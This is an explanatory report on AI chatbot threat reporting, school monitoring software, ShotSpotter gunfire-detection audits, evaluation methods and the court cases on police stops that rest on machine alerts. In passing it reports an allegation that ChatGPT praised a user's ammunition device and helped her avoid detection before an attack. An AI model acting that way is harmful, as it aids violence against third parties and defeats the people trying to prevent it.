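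That argument might not be enough to win the case. If OpenAI is right that Van Rootselaar never mentioned the school, it could argue that even the rule for therapists would not apply, because there was no identifiable victim. A duty written for chatbots would need to cover threats with no specific target, which are common before mass shootings but rare in the cases that shaped the law on therapists.

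The Berkeley case also bears on the province's assertion that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Somebody did call the police about Poddar, and they talked to him and released him because he seemed reasonable and had committed no crime. A report in June 2025 might have ended the same way. Even if Canadian police had held Van Rootselaar for 54 days, as the Brazilian police held the farmer, she would have been free by the end of August. To prevent an attack the following February, the report would have had to lead to something lasting, such as the removal of guns from the house, treatment, or a warning to the school.

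### Schools that read what students type

American schools have used software to scan students' writing for years. Gaggle, one of the best-known products, monitors school accounts and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. In September 2025 it flagged a 13-year-old at a middle school in Volusia County, Florida, who had asked ChatGPT how to kill a friend in the middle of class. According to Geekflare's *Florida Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT About Killing His Friend*, staff told the school's officer, and a deputy arrested the student. He said he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him, The Western Journal reports. The sheriff's office called it "another 'joke' that created an emergency on campus".

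Unlike OpenAI's reviewers, school staff had the boy in their building. Within about fifteen minutes, they could take him out of class, look in his bag, ask what he meant and call his parents. That would have dealt with nearly all the danger. An arrest after that adds little safety, and it teaches other students to type such things somewhere the school can't see.

A 2025 Associated Press investigation found that Gaggle had sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, about 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 came from homework. A precision of about a third is far better than the 1% or less of Baltimore County's gun alerts, but the two figures measure different things. In Lawrence, an alert can count as a real issue if it reveals bullying or a student in distress, even if no one else is in danger.

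The AP also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whom police arrested over an offensive joke in an online chat. She spent the night in a cell, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of these hospitalisations may have saved a child's life, while others may have frightened a child who needed only a conversation. We can't tell from the totals how often either happened, because nobody knows what the children would have done otherwise.

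Software that flags single messages will always have trouble telling jokes from threats. OpenAI's reviewers can read months of conversation before they decide. The Florida boy's question would probably look different beside everything else he typed that week. Schools could get much of the same benefit if a counsellor who knows the student read the surrounding messages before anyone called an officer.

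### What a lower threshold would cost

Suppose OpenAI refers 200 users a quarter, 10 of whom would otherwise attack somebody. It then lowers its threshold and refers 5,000, of whom 16 would attack. These figures are invented, but they resemble what the families' lawyers say the company feared. The extra 4,800 referrals include 6 dangerous people, or one in 800. If a police visit prevents one attack in five, then by the threshold rule the extra referrals are worthwhile only if an attack does at least 4,000 times as much harm as an unwarranted visit.

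Whether preventing one killing justifies 4,000 police visits depends on how the police conduct them. Most people would probably accept that many visits if two officers in ordinary clothes knocked on the door, talked for ten minutes and asked about guns. They would not accept 4,000 dawn raids in which a tactical unit breaks down the door, and some of those raids would themselves kill people. A company that lowers its reporting threshold therefore needs some confidence about what the police will do with weaker reports. OpenAI has little control over that, especially when its information reaches a foreign police force through the FBI.

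Some experts want the law to require reports. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) describes one such proposal and the objections to it. Tim Marple, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, suggests a system like the one that requires banks to report suspicious transactions to regulators. Mike German, formerly of the FBI, thinks that more reports might overwhelm the police. Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, warns that companies legally required to do police work could become agents of the government, which would make their checks unconstitutional searches.

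Zadig's objection is strongest against a law that forces companies to search. US law on child sexual abuse material avoids the problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look. Lawmakers could do the same for threats of violence, but companies would then have the reason Jung describes to stop looking.

German's worry seems smaller when compared with the numbers in that field. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of child exploitation to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Five thousand threat reports a quarter would be a small fraction of that. However, they would take longer to assess, because software can match a known image by its fingerprint but can't assess a sentence about killing someone that way.

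Another advantage of a bank-style system is that reports would go to analysts, who could check things a chatbot company cannot, such as whether the person has a gun licence, a history of violence or a court order against them. They would also see whether another company had reported the same person. For a conversation, these checks are the closest equivalent to confirming an alarm with a second camera. Analysts would close most reports without an officer being sent to anyone's home.

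The drawback is that the government would hold files on thousands of people who have done nothing except write dark things in conversations they thought were private. Those files could leak, or turn up years later in a background check. Strict deletion rules would limit the damage, such as requiring analysts to erase any report they had not acted on within a year. Under that rule, a report made when Van Rootselaar was banned would still have been on file at the time of the attack eight months later.

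Reporting may also stop people from confiding. A lawyer quoted by Waldvogel and De Vynck says that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a therapist, a parent or a friend, without realising who might read them. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states with and without a mandatory duty for therapists to warn, and estimated in 2014 that the duty raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may hide violent thoughts if they expect their therapist to report them, and therapists may avoid patients who have them. Edwards's figure is a single estimate based on differences between states, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting always reduces deaths.

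A therapist who hears about violent thoughts can treat them, but it is less clear what is lost when someone stops confiding in a chatbot. ChatGPT allegedly praised Van Rootselaar's ammunition device and helped her avoid detection, so she would have been no worse off without that conversation. If chatbots become good at calming people down, the argument for privacy gets stronger. Users can also switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company sees their conversations, and the people most determined to carry out an attack have the strongest reason to switch.

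OpenAI's April 2026 test seems about right for calling the police directly, if applied as flexibly as the company describes. Many other users worry a reviewer but have made no clear threat, and OpenAI's main options for them are a ban or nothing. For a teenager, telling a parent is a better first step, unless the parent is the one in danger. For an adult, the first step could be telling a trusted contact. OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adults name someone to receive notifications, but it described the feature as one for people who need support, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to sign up.

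When OpenAI refers a case, it should send ChatGPT's replies along with the user's messages, and say when the user last wrote and which claims the police could verify. It should also say what its reviewers don't know, which will usually include whether the person has a gun.

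## Measuring performance once the system is running

After a school or city chooses a threshold, a review process and a set of responses, it has to find out whether they work. Auditors and academics have studied ShotSpotter more than any other automated alarm. They disagree about its value, partly because some counted shell casings and arrests while others measured how long people waited after calling 911.

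### New York's 2024 audit

Auditors for the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, looked up what officers found after every ShotSpotter alert they answered in June 2023.

| What police recorded | Alerts | Share | Average time at the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | not reported |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes |
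| Total | 940 | 100% | |

Police confirm a shooting if they find a gun, shell casings, video, a victim or a witness, if they make an arrest on the spot, or if someone also called 911 to report it. Alerts in the other two groups took up 426.9 hours of police time, assuming one officer per alert, or twice that if officers went in pairs. The police department replied that officers already on patrol answer these alerts, so the alerts cost no overtime. It also said that officers sometimes leave before the recorded closing time, which would make the auditors' figure too high.

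Officers reached the scene 3 minutes 50 seconds after a ShotSpotter alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. The publicly reported gap of about 5 minutes came from comparing ShotSpotter alerts with 911 calls about all kinds of emergencies, including robberies.

The police objected that the auditors started timing when someone called 911, although a witness may wait minutes before calling. The delay is hard to measure in New York, but the criminologist Eric Piza measured it in Kansas City. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* summarises his finding that alerts there came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same shots. If New Yorkers take as long, the real advantage is about 3 minutes 11 seconds, nearly double the auditors' figure but still well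 short of 5 minutes.

In 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings (27%), nobody called 911 and the alert was the only reason police came. The true share is probably higher. A 911 call is one of the ways to confirm a shooting, so shootings without a call are more likely to stay unconfirmed.

The 33 confirmed shootings that nobody else reported are a better measure of what New York gets for its money than the 940 alerts or the 122 confirmed shootings. Police spent about 13 hours on unconfirmed and unfounded alerts for each of those 33. The city later renewed the contract for three years at about $21.8 million, according to The Conversation (2026). If June 2023 was typical, it pays roughly $18,000 for each of these shootings. Whether that is a good price depends mostly on how many of the 33 left someone wounded, which the audit did not report.

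### A contract that ignores false alarms

New York's contract measures ShotSpotter's performance with this formula:

published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

The company must score at least 90%. It owes the city two weeks' fees for any borough that falls short in two months of a quarter. The standard covers only outdoor, unsilenced gunfire from ordinary ammunition larger than .25 calibre.

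In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts for Manhattan. Police told it about 25 shootings that the sensors had not detected and 5 that the software or a reviewer had dismissed. The score was therefore 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. If the company had also sent 165 alerts for firecrackers and slammed doors, police would have made 165 wasted trips, but the score would have been 270 ÷ 300, or 90%, and the company would have met its target.

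A reviewer who issues an alert for a doubtful sound raises the score whether or not it was a gunshot, while dismissing the sound can only lower the score. However, nobody has shown that the company padded its alerts.

The formula also counts every alert as a success, even if police found nothing, but counts a miss only if police confirmed the shooting. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 misses, for a score of 88%. If police confirmed 17% to 20% of those alerts, as assumed earlier, ShotSpotter detected only about 55% to 59% of the confirmed shootings. Some unconfirmed alerts were real, so its sensitivity may have been higher.

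Missed gunshots come to light mainly through 911 calls, and people may call less once they know about the microphones. In Detroit, calls about gunshots fell by 47% in areas that got ShotSpotter but recovered after about a year, according to The Conversation. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) cites a study that found a fall of about 30% in St. Louis. If half of the Manhattan misses in February 2022 had gone unreported, the measured detection rate would have risen from 78% to 87.5% with no change in what the system detected.

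In the first half of 2023, every borough's contract score was above 90%, while the share of alerts that police confirmed fell to 8–13%, from 17–20% in the months sampled from 2022. The company may have sent police more doubtful sounds, or there may have been fewer shootings, but the contract score can't distinguish between these explanations.

In February 2025 Brad Lander, then New York City's comptroller, refused to register the renewal of the city's ShotSpotter contract because of procedural faults. In his office's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), he added that the contract gave the vendor, SoundThinking, "no incentive" to correct false positives. SoundThinking replied that the contract did have performance standards and penalties, but the penalties apply only to misses.

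### Why unconfirmed does not mean false

In the same statement, Lander called nearly 87% of ShotSpotter's alerts "false positives". That figure combines the 5% that police found to be something other than gunfire with the 82% that they could neither confirm nor rule out.

Gunfire often leaves no evidence for police to find. Revolvers don't eject casings when fired, a shooter can pick up casings or fire from a moving car, and witnesses may not want to talk to police. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* makes similar points and adds that officers may arrive late or have little time to search.

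ShotSpotter's precision in June 2023 could therefore have been anywhere from 13%, if no unconfirmed alert was real, to 95%, if all of them were. Lander's figure is the bottom of that range. SoundThinking claims a precision above the top of it, citing a false positive rate of 0.5% across all its customers, as calculated by the analytics firm Edgeworth Analytics. In June 2023, New York's police recorded ten times that rate, counting only alerts they could show were wrong. The company's figure is probably lower because it depends on police to report errors, which they have little reason to do.

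The company also argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, since it comes with a recording, a time and a place. The recording is evidence, but the audit was testing the company's judgment that it contains gunfire, so that judgment can't count as proof.

Duke University's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024) covers a one-year pilot in Durham, North Carolina, in which police received 1,447 notifications of gunfire in the area with sensors. Of these, 57% came only from ShotSpotter, 28% only from 911 and 15% from both. Police confirmed 282 shootings, and ShotSpotter alone had reported 26% of them, according to Axios' *How ShotSpotter did in Durham during its one-year pilot* (2024).

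Based on those numbers, police confirmed about 9% of the notifications that came only from ShotSpotter and at most about 34% of those that included a 911 call. Even when someone called, police found no proof about two times in three, which is good reason not to treat unconfirmed alerts as false. But they confirmed ShotSpotter-only alerts about a quarter as often as those with a 911 call. Many of the ShotSpotter-only alerts may have been false alarms, or people may be less likely to call about shots that hit nobody, and those shots also leave less evidence.

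An independent listening test would help more than further argument. The city could pick 200 unconfirmed recordings at random and mix them with recordings of known gunfire and known fireworks. Acoustic experts with no ties to the company would classify them all without knowing which were which. Their answers on the known recordings would show how often they make mistakes, and 200 unconfirmed recordings would be enough to estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, what share sound like gunfire.

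### What Chicago's records left out

Chicago's inspector general examined all 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts that the city's police answered between January 2020 and May 2021. Police found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. But 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. The share rises to 10.9% without those alerts, and would be 26% if all of them had involved a gun crime.

The recorded outcome often gave little information about what officers had found. Chicago officers closed 29,480 alerts with the code for "Other Police Service", which could cover firecrackers, an empty street or a witness who would not talk. New York classified 5% of its alerts as unfounded, but Chicago's codes did not identify unfounded alerts.

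Chicago Office of Inspector General staff also tried to find out how often alerts led police to stop people. They could link 1,056 alerts to stops of 1,740 people, and fewer than two in ten of the stops turned up a gun. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert. The staff read a sample of 72 and found that many officers had cited how often alerts occurred in an area, not a particular alert. Someone may therefore have been stopped partly because a neighbourhood had many alerts, most of them unconfirmed. A count of what officers find at each scene misses this effect.

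SoundThinking replied that the inspector general had studied how police used the tool during a pandemic and a period of civil unrest, not how accurate it was. By the company's analysis, ShotSpotter alerted police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 callers did in those 17 months. That would be the strongest argument for the system if outsiders could check it. Rob Vargas, a University of Chicago sociologist who has studied the system, told aldermen that the company owns the sensor data, which left the city with no way to vet the company's claims, according to WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*.

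### Two arrests or 373

Tian An Wong, Divya Ramjee and colleagues used a public records request to get the outcomes of 5,853 alerts from ShotSpotter's first deployment in Detroit. Two alerts (0.03%) led to an arrest, and 798 (13.6%) led police to a gun. Their paper was still under peer review when they described it in The Conversation.

The arrest figure is hard to believe because police are unlikely to have recovered guns after 798 alerts but made arrests after only two. The records probably missed arrests that came later or that officers filed under another number. The researchers say that arrests are a poor measure of success, and that what matters is whether they helped reduce shootings.

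The police chief and the company give much higher numbers for later years, after ShotSpotter covered more of the city. The chief said it had led to 78 arrests in 2025, but had given the figure as 256 at an earlier meeting. SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate* claims 373 arrests in 2024 and more than 24,000 alerts over three years. Using the average number of alerts per year, that is about one arrest for every 21 alerts, or 5%. A 5% arrest rate contributed to Houston's decision not to renew its contract, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026).

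Counting all arrests for shootings, with and without ShotSpotter, is better because nobody has to decide which alert led to which arrest. The Ford School reports that the Detroit researchers did this and found no effect on weekly arrests for non-fatal shootings or monthly arrests for homicide. Piza reached a similar conclusion in Chicago and Kansas City. Northeastern University reports that police responded faster, but gun violence did not fall and police did not solve more shootings.

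### Delays for other 911 callers

An officer searching a pavement for casings can't answer another call. The economists Topper and Ferrazares measured this effect in *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (2023), a draft they later published in the Journal of Human Resources as *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (2026).

Chicago put ShotSpotter into 12 of its 22 police districts, one after another, between January 2017 and May 2018. The researchers compared the change in response times to the most urgent 911 calls in districts that had the system with the change in districts that did not have it yet or never got it. This approach, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that affected the whole city equally, such as the season or a shortage of officers.

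After ShotSpotter was introduced, dispatchers took about a minute (23%) longer to send an officer to an urgent 911 call, and officers took nearly two minutes (13%) longer to arrive. The delays were worse on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, as one would expect if alerts were using up police time. Urgent calls were 8% to 9% less likely to end in an arrest, and domestic battery calls were 14% less likely.

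The dispatch figure is more reliable than the arrival figure because the dispatch data were complete. About 45% of arrival times were missing, probably because officers forgot to report them. The researchers ran extra checks on this, but nobody can recover the missing times. Chicago also opened new police analysis centres in many of the same districts at nearly the same time, which makes it harder to isolate ShotSpotter's effect.

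The draft reports one possible benefit, fewer gun-related 911 calls involving an injured victim, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

Chicago sent about 3.35 officers to each alert, and ShotSpotter took up about 75 officer hours a day. If New York sent as many officers to each alert, its 426.9 hours would become about 1,430. In Detroit, where the researchers found no change in response times, the first deployment produced roughly ten alerts a day, compared with about 70 in Chicago. The size of the delay may therefore depend on how many alerts a city gets and how many officers it has to spare.

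### The dispute over Chicago's shutdown

Chicago switched off its ShotSpotter sensors in September 2024. *Chicago After Shotspotter* (Vargas and colleagues, UChicago Justice Project, May 2026) compares response times for urgent 911 calls in the six months before and after the shutoff. Police responded 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost their sensors, roughly twice the improvement in areas that never had them.

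Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had ended the contract, welcomed the study. SoundThinking raised two fair objections. It said the first six months were mostly summer and the second mostly winter, when police are less busy. It also pointed out that response times fell by about two minutes in areas that had never had sensors, so ShotSpotter could account for at most 2.2 of the 4.2 minutes.

The project also compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which avoids most of the seasonal problem. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that used to have sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere, a difference of about 1.3 minutes. The company had predicted that a year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect.

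The company's strongest remaining objection is that the two groups of areas are very different. Chicago put sensors where gunfire was most common, and homicides fell by 32% in those areas after the shutdown, so police there would have had more time for other calls even if the sensors had stayed on. The project reports no test of whether chance could explain the gap.

SoundThinking also criticizes the study for leaving out calls about gunshots. WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) explains that police data did not always separate ShotSpotter alerts from 911 calls about gunfire. Excluding gunshot calls makes sense for measuring whether other callers got help sooner, but the study therefore can't show whether gunshot victims now wait longer.

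Vargas told WTTW that ShotSpotter had clearly "wasted officers' time", but later told aldermen, "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers." The data support only the second statement. Still, the result is similar in direction and size to Topper and Ferrazares', so the two studies together make a real delay of a minute or two more likely than either does alone.

A different University of Chicago group, the Crime Lab, estimated that ShotSpotter saved about 85 lives a year in the city. It compared shootings on both sides of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors, and found that victims died about 4 percentage points less often where there were sensors. SoundThinking, which cites the estimate, puts the chance that it is right at roughly three in four. The Crime Lab published the estimate in a newspaper article, which probably doesn't include enough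 detail to check it.

Even if the true figure is only half the estimate, the lives saved could easily outweigh a two-minute delay for other callers. The estimate is consistent with Piza's results, because the number of shootings can stay the same while more victims survive. But Chicago never used ShotSpotter to send paramedics, so any benefit would have to come from police reaching victims sooner and treating them, driving them to hospital or making it safe for an ambulance to approach.

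### What a pilot can settle

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off its Wi-Fi weapons detector in November 2026, when the detector fell short of the hoped-for 95% accuracy. The school had kept its older walk-through detector, so its security never depended on the new one. It will get its money back because it never put the new system into full operation, TechSpot reports.

A school that replaces its old scanners or signs a long contract before testing a new detector may keep it even if it performs poorly, because giving it up would be expensive or embarrassing.

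The weak part of Hempfield's plan was its target, because a detector can have high "accuracy" and still miss weapons or raise mostly false alarms. Chicago's requirements for a ShotSpotter replacement have the same flaw, since the city wants gunfire reported within 60 seconds "with 95% accuracy". Under New York's formula, a vendor could reach 95% by sending more false alerts.

CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" for the unreliable results. If the building was the problem, other schools helping to develop the detector can't tell from Hempfield's results how well it will work for them, and each will have to run its own test. Neither the school nor the company has published how many alerts there were or how many staged weapons the detector found, so other schools have little to learn from except the decision to stop.

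Durham's pilot was more useful to other cities because outside evaluators designed the measurements and published the counts. It ran for a full year, covering every season, and police responded the same way to every report of gunfire, whether from a sensor or a caller.

### Testing before anyone responds

A new system should begin with a silent trial, in which alerts go to an evaluation team but police don't act on them. A month is usually enough to count false alarms. Someone should still look at every alert promptly, and anyone who clearly sees a gun should call 911 as they would without the software. Reviewers should record what they would have done about each alert, so that the district can count how many armed responses it would have made.

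For gunfire sensors, the team can compare alerts with 911 calls and send someone to look for casings the next morning. That search will find fewer casings than an immediate one, so the trial will understate how many alerts were real.

A silent trial can't show what the response achieves or how it disadvantages other callers. A city could measure both by sending police to ShotSpotter alerts only in randomly chosen weeks. Over a year, this would give 26 weeks with a response and 26 without, spread across the seasons, which would avoid the arguments about summer and winter in Chicago. But police would not hear about some shootings in the weeks without a response. A city that finds this unacceptable could instead choose at random which neighbourhoods get sensors first, since it probably can't install them everywhere at once.

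The buyer also needs a staged test with real guns. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021) describes one run by ShotSpotter's engineers. They fired three guns at nine positions in Pittsburgh and located 96% of the shots to within 15 metres when at least six sensors took part. The engineers were testing the location calculation, so they analysed the recordings afterwards, already knowing that every sound was a gunshot. The test did not measure whether reviewers under time pressure would have recognised the shots or mistaken fireworks for gunfire.

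A buyer's own test should go through the normal review process and include harmless sounds or objects. If a system detects all 60 planted guns in a test, its miss rate for guns of that kind is probably below 5%. The police need to know about the test in advance. The buyer should repeat it after any major software update.

### A log of every alert

Auditors in both cities had trouble measuring performance because the records were not designed for it. In New York, arrival times and closing times were in separate databases, and staff had to match them by hand. In Chicago, about 80% of the stop reports that the inspector general matched to alerts gave only the last five digits of a ten-digit event number.

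A useful log would give each alert one number, which follows it through every agency, and would record the following:

| What to record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Times of the event, alert, review decision, dispatch, arrival and departure | Where delays arise, and how many officer hours each alert takes |
| Score, reviewer's decision and any cancellation | Whether scores and reviewers are reliable |
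| Time of the first independent report, such as a 911 call | What the system added |
| Outcome as real, shown to be false, or unresolved, with the evidence | The range within which precision must lie |
| Any change to that outcome after 90 days | Shootings confirmed late |
| People stopped, searched, handcuffed or hurt, and whether officers drew guns | Harm from the response |
| Real guns or shootings that the system missed | Sensitivity |

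The 90-day check addresses the New York police department's complaint that the auditors counted only what officers found when they first responded. The department said later evidence might confirm more shootings, but it had not tracked whether this happened.

Recording harm matters even when the alert is correct. Johnson blamed ShotSpotter for the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom a Chicago officer shot while responding to an alert in March 2021. Toledo's death would be missing from a log that showed only whether there had been gunfire.

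The contract should give the buyer the right to keep and publish all of this. According to Ramjee, SoundThinking treats raw audio and its algorithms as its own property, and its contracts usually limit how cities may store, analyse or release the data they receive.

### Publishing the rates

The buyer should publish, every three months, the number of alerts, the shares that were real, false and unresolved, the number of known misses, and the officer hours. It should also publish how many real dangers the system detected that nobody else had reported. In 2024 Chicago's council ordered police to publish several of these figures, including how often sensors detected gunshots that nobody reported to 911, according to WBEZ (2024).

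Medians are more useful than averages for measuring response times. In Detroit, the average response time for ShotSpotter alerts was over 39 minutes because a few responses took extremely long. The median was 6.9 minutes, slightly faster than the 7.6 minutes for 911 calls about gunfire, according to Route Fifty's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026). Very long responses should still be reported separately, since a victim may have waited two hours for help. The number of missing times should be reported too. A researcher asked about Chicago's figures told South Side Weekly that officers' failure to mark themselves as on the scene might vary with who had reported the shots, which would distort the comparison.

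New York's police warned that shooting figures keep changing and that outsiders could misinterpret them. Police publish crime statistics despite the same problem, and revise them. Some departments don't disclose that they have the system. Trujillo, Perhala and colleagues (2026), in *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis*, recorded police radio in 34 cities and showed that outsiders can tell which cities use ShotSpotter by how often officers say its name.

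### When to stop

Before the system starts, while nobody has a reputation to protect, a buyer should write down what results would make it stop using the system. New York's auditors advised the police not to renew ShotSpotter without a fuller evaluation. The department replied that it could not feasibly complete one before the renewal, although almost six months remained, and later renewed the contract. Such an evaluation would be hard to skip if the contract ended on a fixed date unless the council or school board voted to continue after seeing the published figures.

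The rule also needs numbers. Suppose a school board decides that armed responses are worthwhile only if officers find a real gun in at least one in 20. If they find none in 59 responses in a row, the true rate is probably below one in 20, and the school should stop sending armed officers in response to these alerts. A system that is right one time in ten would have only about a 0.2% chance of being wrong 59 times in a row, so the rule would rarely end armed responses to alerts from a system that accurate.

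Instead of switching the software off, a school can return to a silent trial, or send an officer to observe, while it finds out what went wrong. Some events should trigger that step immediately, such as an armed stop after someone has cancelled the alert. Under such a rule, Baltimore County would have paused police responses to its camera alerts after the armed stop at Kenwood. Instead, officers searched Parkville High School 18 days later because of another false alarm.

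There should also be a limit on misses, for example no more than one in ten planted guns. Missing records should count as a failure too, because otherwise an agency could avoid the rule by not writing down what it found. If 5% or more of alerts have no recorded outcome after 90 days, the agency should have to fix its records before it can renew. In Chicago, a sixth of alerts had no recorded outcome.

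Someone who neither sold nor bought the system should decide whether it has crossed a limit. In New York that could be the comptroller, and in a school district it could be the state inspector general.

A city that stops using gunshot sensors should keep measuring results, because switching them off can do harm that is easy to overlook. Alderman Peter Chico, whose Chicago ward had sensors, says that shooting victims are now left in the street because people who hear shots don't call 911. The city could check this by comparing how many gunshot victims police or paramedics found without any call about shots before and after September 2024, and how long each had been lying there. If the number has risen sharply, Chicago has a reason to speed up its search for a replacement.

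## Who answers for an alarm that goes wrong

Good records show how often a system errs, but they don't help someone police have already handcuffed by mistake. That person can sue, and in the United States the case depends first on how much evidence the officers had.

### What police need before they stop someone

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars public officials from making unreasonable searches and seizures. Police may briefly stop a person if specific facts give them reasonable suspicion of a crime, even if the chance that they are right is well below 50%. They need probable cause, a higher standard, to arrest someone. Courts avoid giving a percentage for either standard.

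In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found one, but the Supreme Court ruled that the tip did not justify the search because nothing showed that the caller was reliable. The Court did not decide whether officials could search someone in a school on weaker evidence.

A camera alert comes with a picture, so officers can check it in a way they could not check that call. Two federal appeals courts have considered cases in which police acted on a machine's report, one about a number plate and the other about gunfire.

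### The number plate that nobody read

Cameras on San Francisco police cars read passing number plates and compare them with a list of wanted vehicles. On the night of 30 March 2009, one camera misread a single digit on Denise Green's plate and matched it to a stolen vehicle. Sessions (2014) describes what followed in *Denise Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, an opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

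The photograph was too blurry to read. The officers in the camera car already had a suspect in custody, so one of them radioed the plate number and described a dark Lexus, in case another officer could act on the match. A dispatcher replied that the plate was wanted but belonged to a grey GMC truck. Sergeant Ja Han Kim, who was patrolling nearby, followed Green and stopped behind her at a red light. Nothing blocked his view of her plate, but he did not read all of it. Once other officers arrived, he pulled her over. They pointed guns at Green, a 47-year-old with no criminal record, and Kim handcuffed her on her knees. He checked the full number only after officers had searched her and her car.

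The court said an unconfirmed match could not justify the stop by itself. It relied on the police department's own practice of checking every match, and the city did not dispute the point. The ruling therefore does not settle how much weight alerts from other machines deserve.

The dispute was over who should have checked the plate. The city said this was the job of the officers in the camera car, and that Kim could assume they had done it. The trial judge agreed and ruled for the city without a trial. The appeals court reversed because the department had no policy giving the job to either officer, and nobody had told Kim that anyone had read the plate. Officers who receive incomplete information have a duty to ask for more. The court left it to a jury to decide whether the stop was lawful, whether it amounted to an arrest and whether the officers used too much force.

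The opinion also lists the usual circumstances in which officers may point guns at someone or handcuff them during a brief stop, none of which applied to Green. These are when the person is uncooperative or seems likely to flee, when police have information that the person is armed, and when a violent crime has just happened or is about to happen.

### Gunfire in Peoria

At 4:40 a.m. on 29 July 2018, ShotSpotter reported two gunshots on a street in Peoria, Illinois, and soon afterwards three more. While Officer Travis Ellefritz drove there, a dispatcher told him that several cars were leaving and a man was running away. Ellefritz saw one car coming towards him and stopped it. Terrill Rickmon was in the passenger seat with a gunshot wound in his leg and a handgun under the seat. His criminal record barred him from having a gun, and he argued that the court should exclude the handgun as evidence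 because the stop was unlawful.

The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled against Rickmon. Flaum (2020), in *United States of America v. Terrill A. Rickmon, Sr*, compared a ShotSpotter alert to an anonymous tip and doubted that one alert would justify a stop. But the dispatcher had also given Ellefritz details from 911 calls, and the car was the only one he saw on the street, driving away from the shots about five and a half minutes after the first alert. The court also allowed police to act on less corroboration in an emergency such as a shooting. Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented, saying that the facts did not support reasonable suspicion, according to Quarles & Brady, the law firm that represented Rickmon.

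Even a correct gunfire alert is weak evidence against any one person. Suppose an alert has a 50% chance of being real and police find 20 people on the block, one of whom fired if anyone did. Each of them has a 2.5% chance of being the shooter. Officers need other evidence pointing to a particular person, such as a description or a single car leaving an empty street.

The judges did not decide how reliable ShotSpotter is. The evidence in the case did not show how often Peoria had received wrong alerts, and Rickmon had declined to press the point. In a brief in the Pennsylvania case *Commonwealth v. Foster*, the Innocence Project (2025) argued that only proper testing can establish the reliability that a stop requires, and that ShotSpotter has not undergone it. *Florida v. Harris* (2013) is an obstacle to that argument. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to make police produce a drug-sniffing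 dog's record in the field because the justices thought controlled tests were a better guide. On that reasoning, a city could defend its detector with good results from a staged test, but a city that had never run one would have little evidence that its detector was reliable.

Courts also see an unrepresentative set of alerts, because people ask a court to exclude evidence only if police found some. Someone whom police stop after a false alert and then release has nothing to exclude, so no judge hears about the stop unless that person sues, as Green did. *Bang!*, a law review article about ShotSpotter, criticises judges for deferring to police when an officer's hunch turns out to be right.

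Another part of the ruling matters for cancelled alerts. A caller had told the 911 centre about "a bunch of gunfire" and five cars heading north, but the dispatcher did not pass this on to Ellefritz. The court said that the government could not use the caller's report to justify the stop, because an officer's suspicion has to rest on information the officer received. At Kenwood High School, the officers were not told that the alert was false.

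### What the Kenwood students have to prove

The four students whom armed police stopped at Kenwood are suing nearly everyone who handled the alert. The defendants include the district's executive director of school safety, one of the three people who correctly cancelled the alert. The students allege that school officials had no adequate procedure to stop an armed response to a false alert, so the director's correct decision that evening is no defence to that claim.

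| Who | What they controlled | What the students allege |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert | The software, the first human review and the cancellation notice | Negligence in providing the service |
| School board and school officials | Who received alerts, staff training and contact with police | Inadequate procedures, and a principal who sent on a cancelled alert |
| Baltimore County, including its police | Whether a cancellation reached dispatchers and patrol officers | Failure to stop the response |
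| The officers | What to ask on the way, and whether to draw guns, handcuff and search | Unlawful search, false arrest and false imprisonment |

The officers have a defence that Kim lacked, because they had heard that someone had a gun. The Ninth Circuit allows drawn guns and handcuffs in that circumstance, among others. The reasoning in the Peoria case also helps them if nobody had told them about the cancellation. Maryland judges may follow those rulings but do not have to, since both come from courts in other parts of the country.

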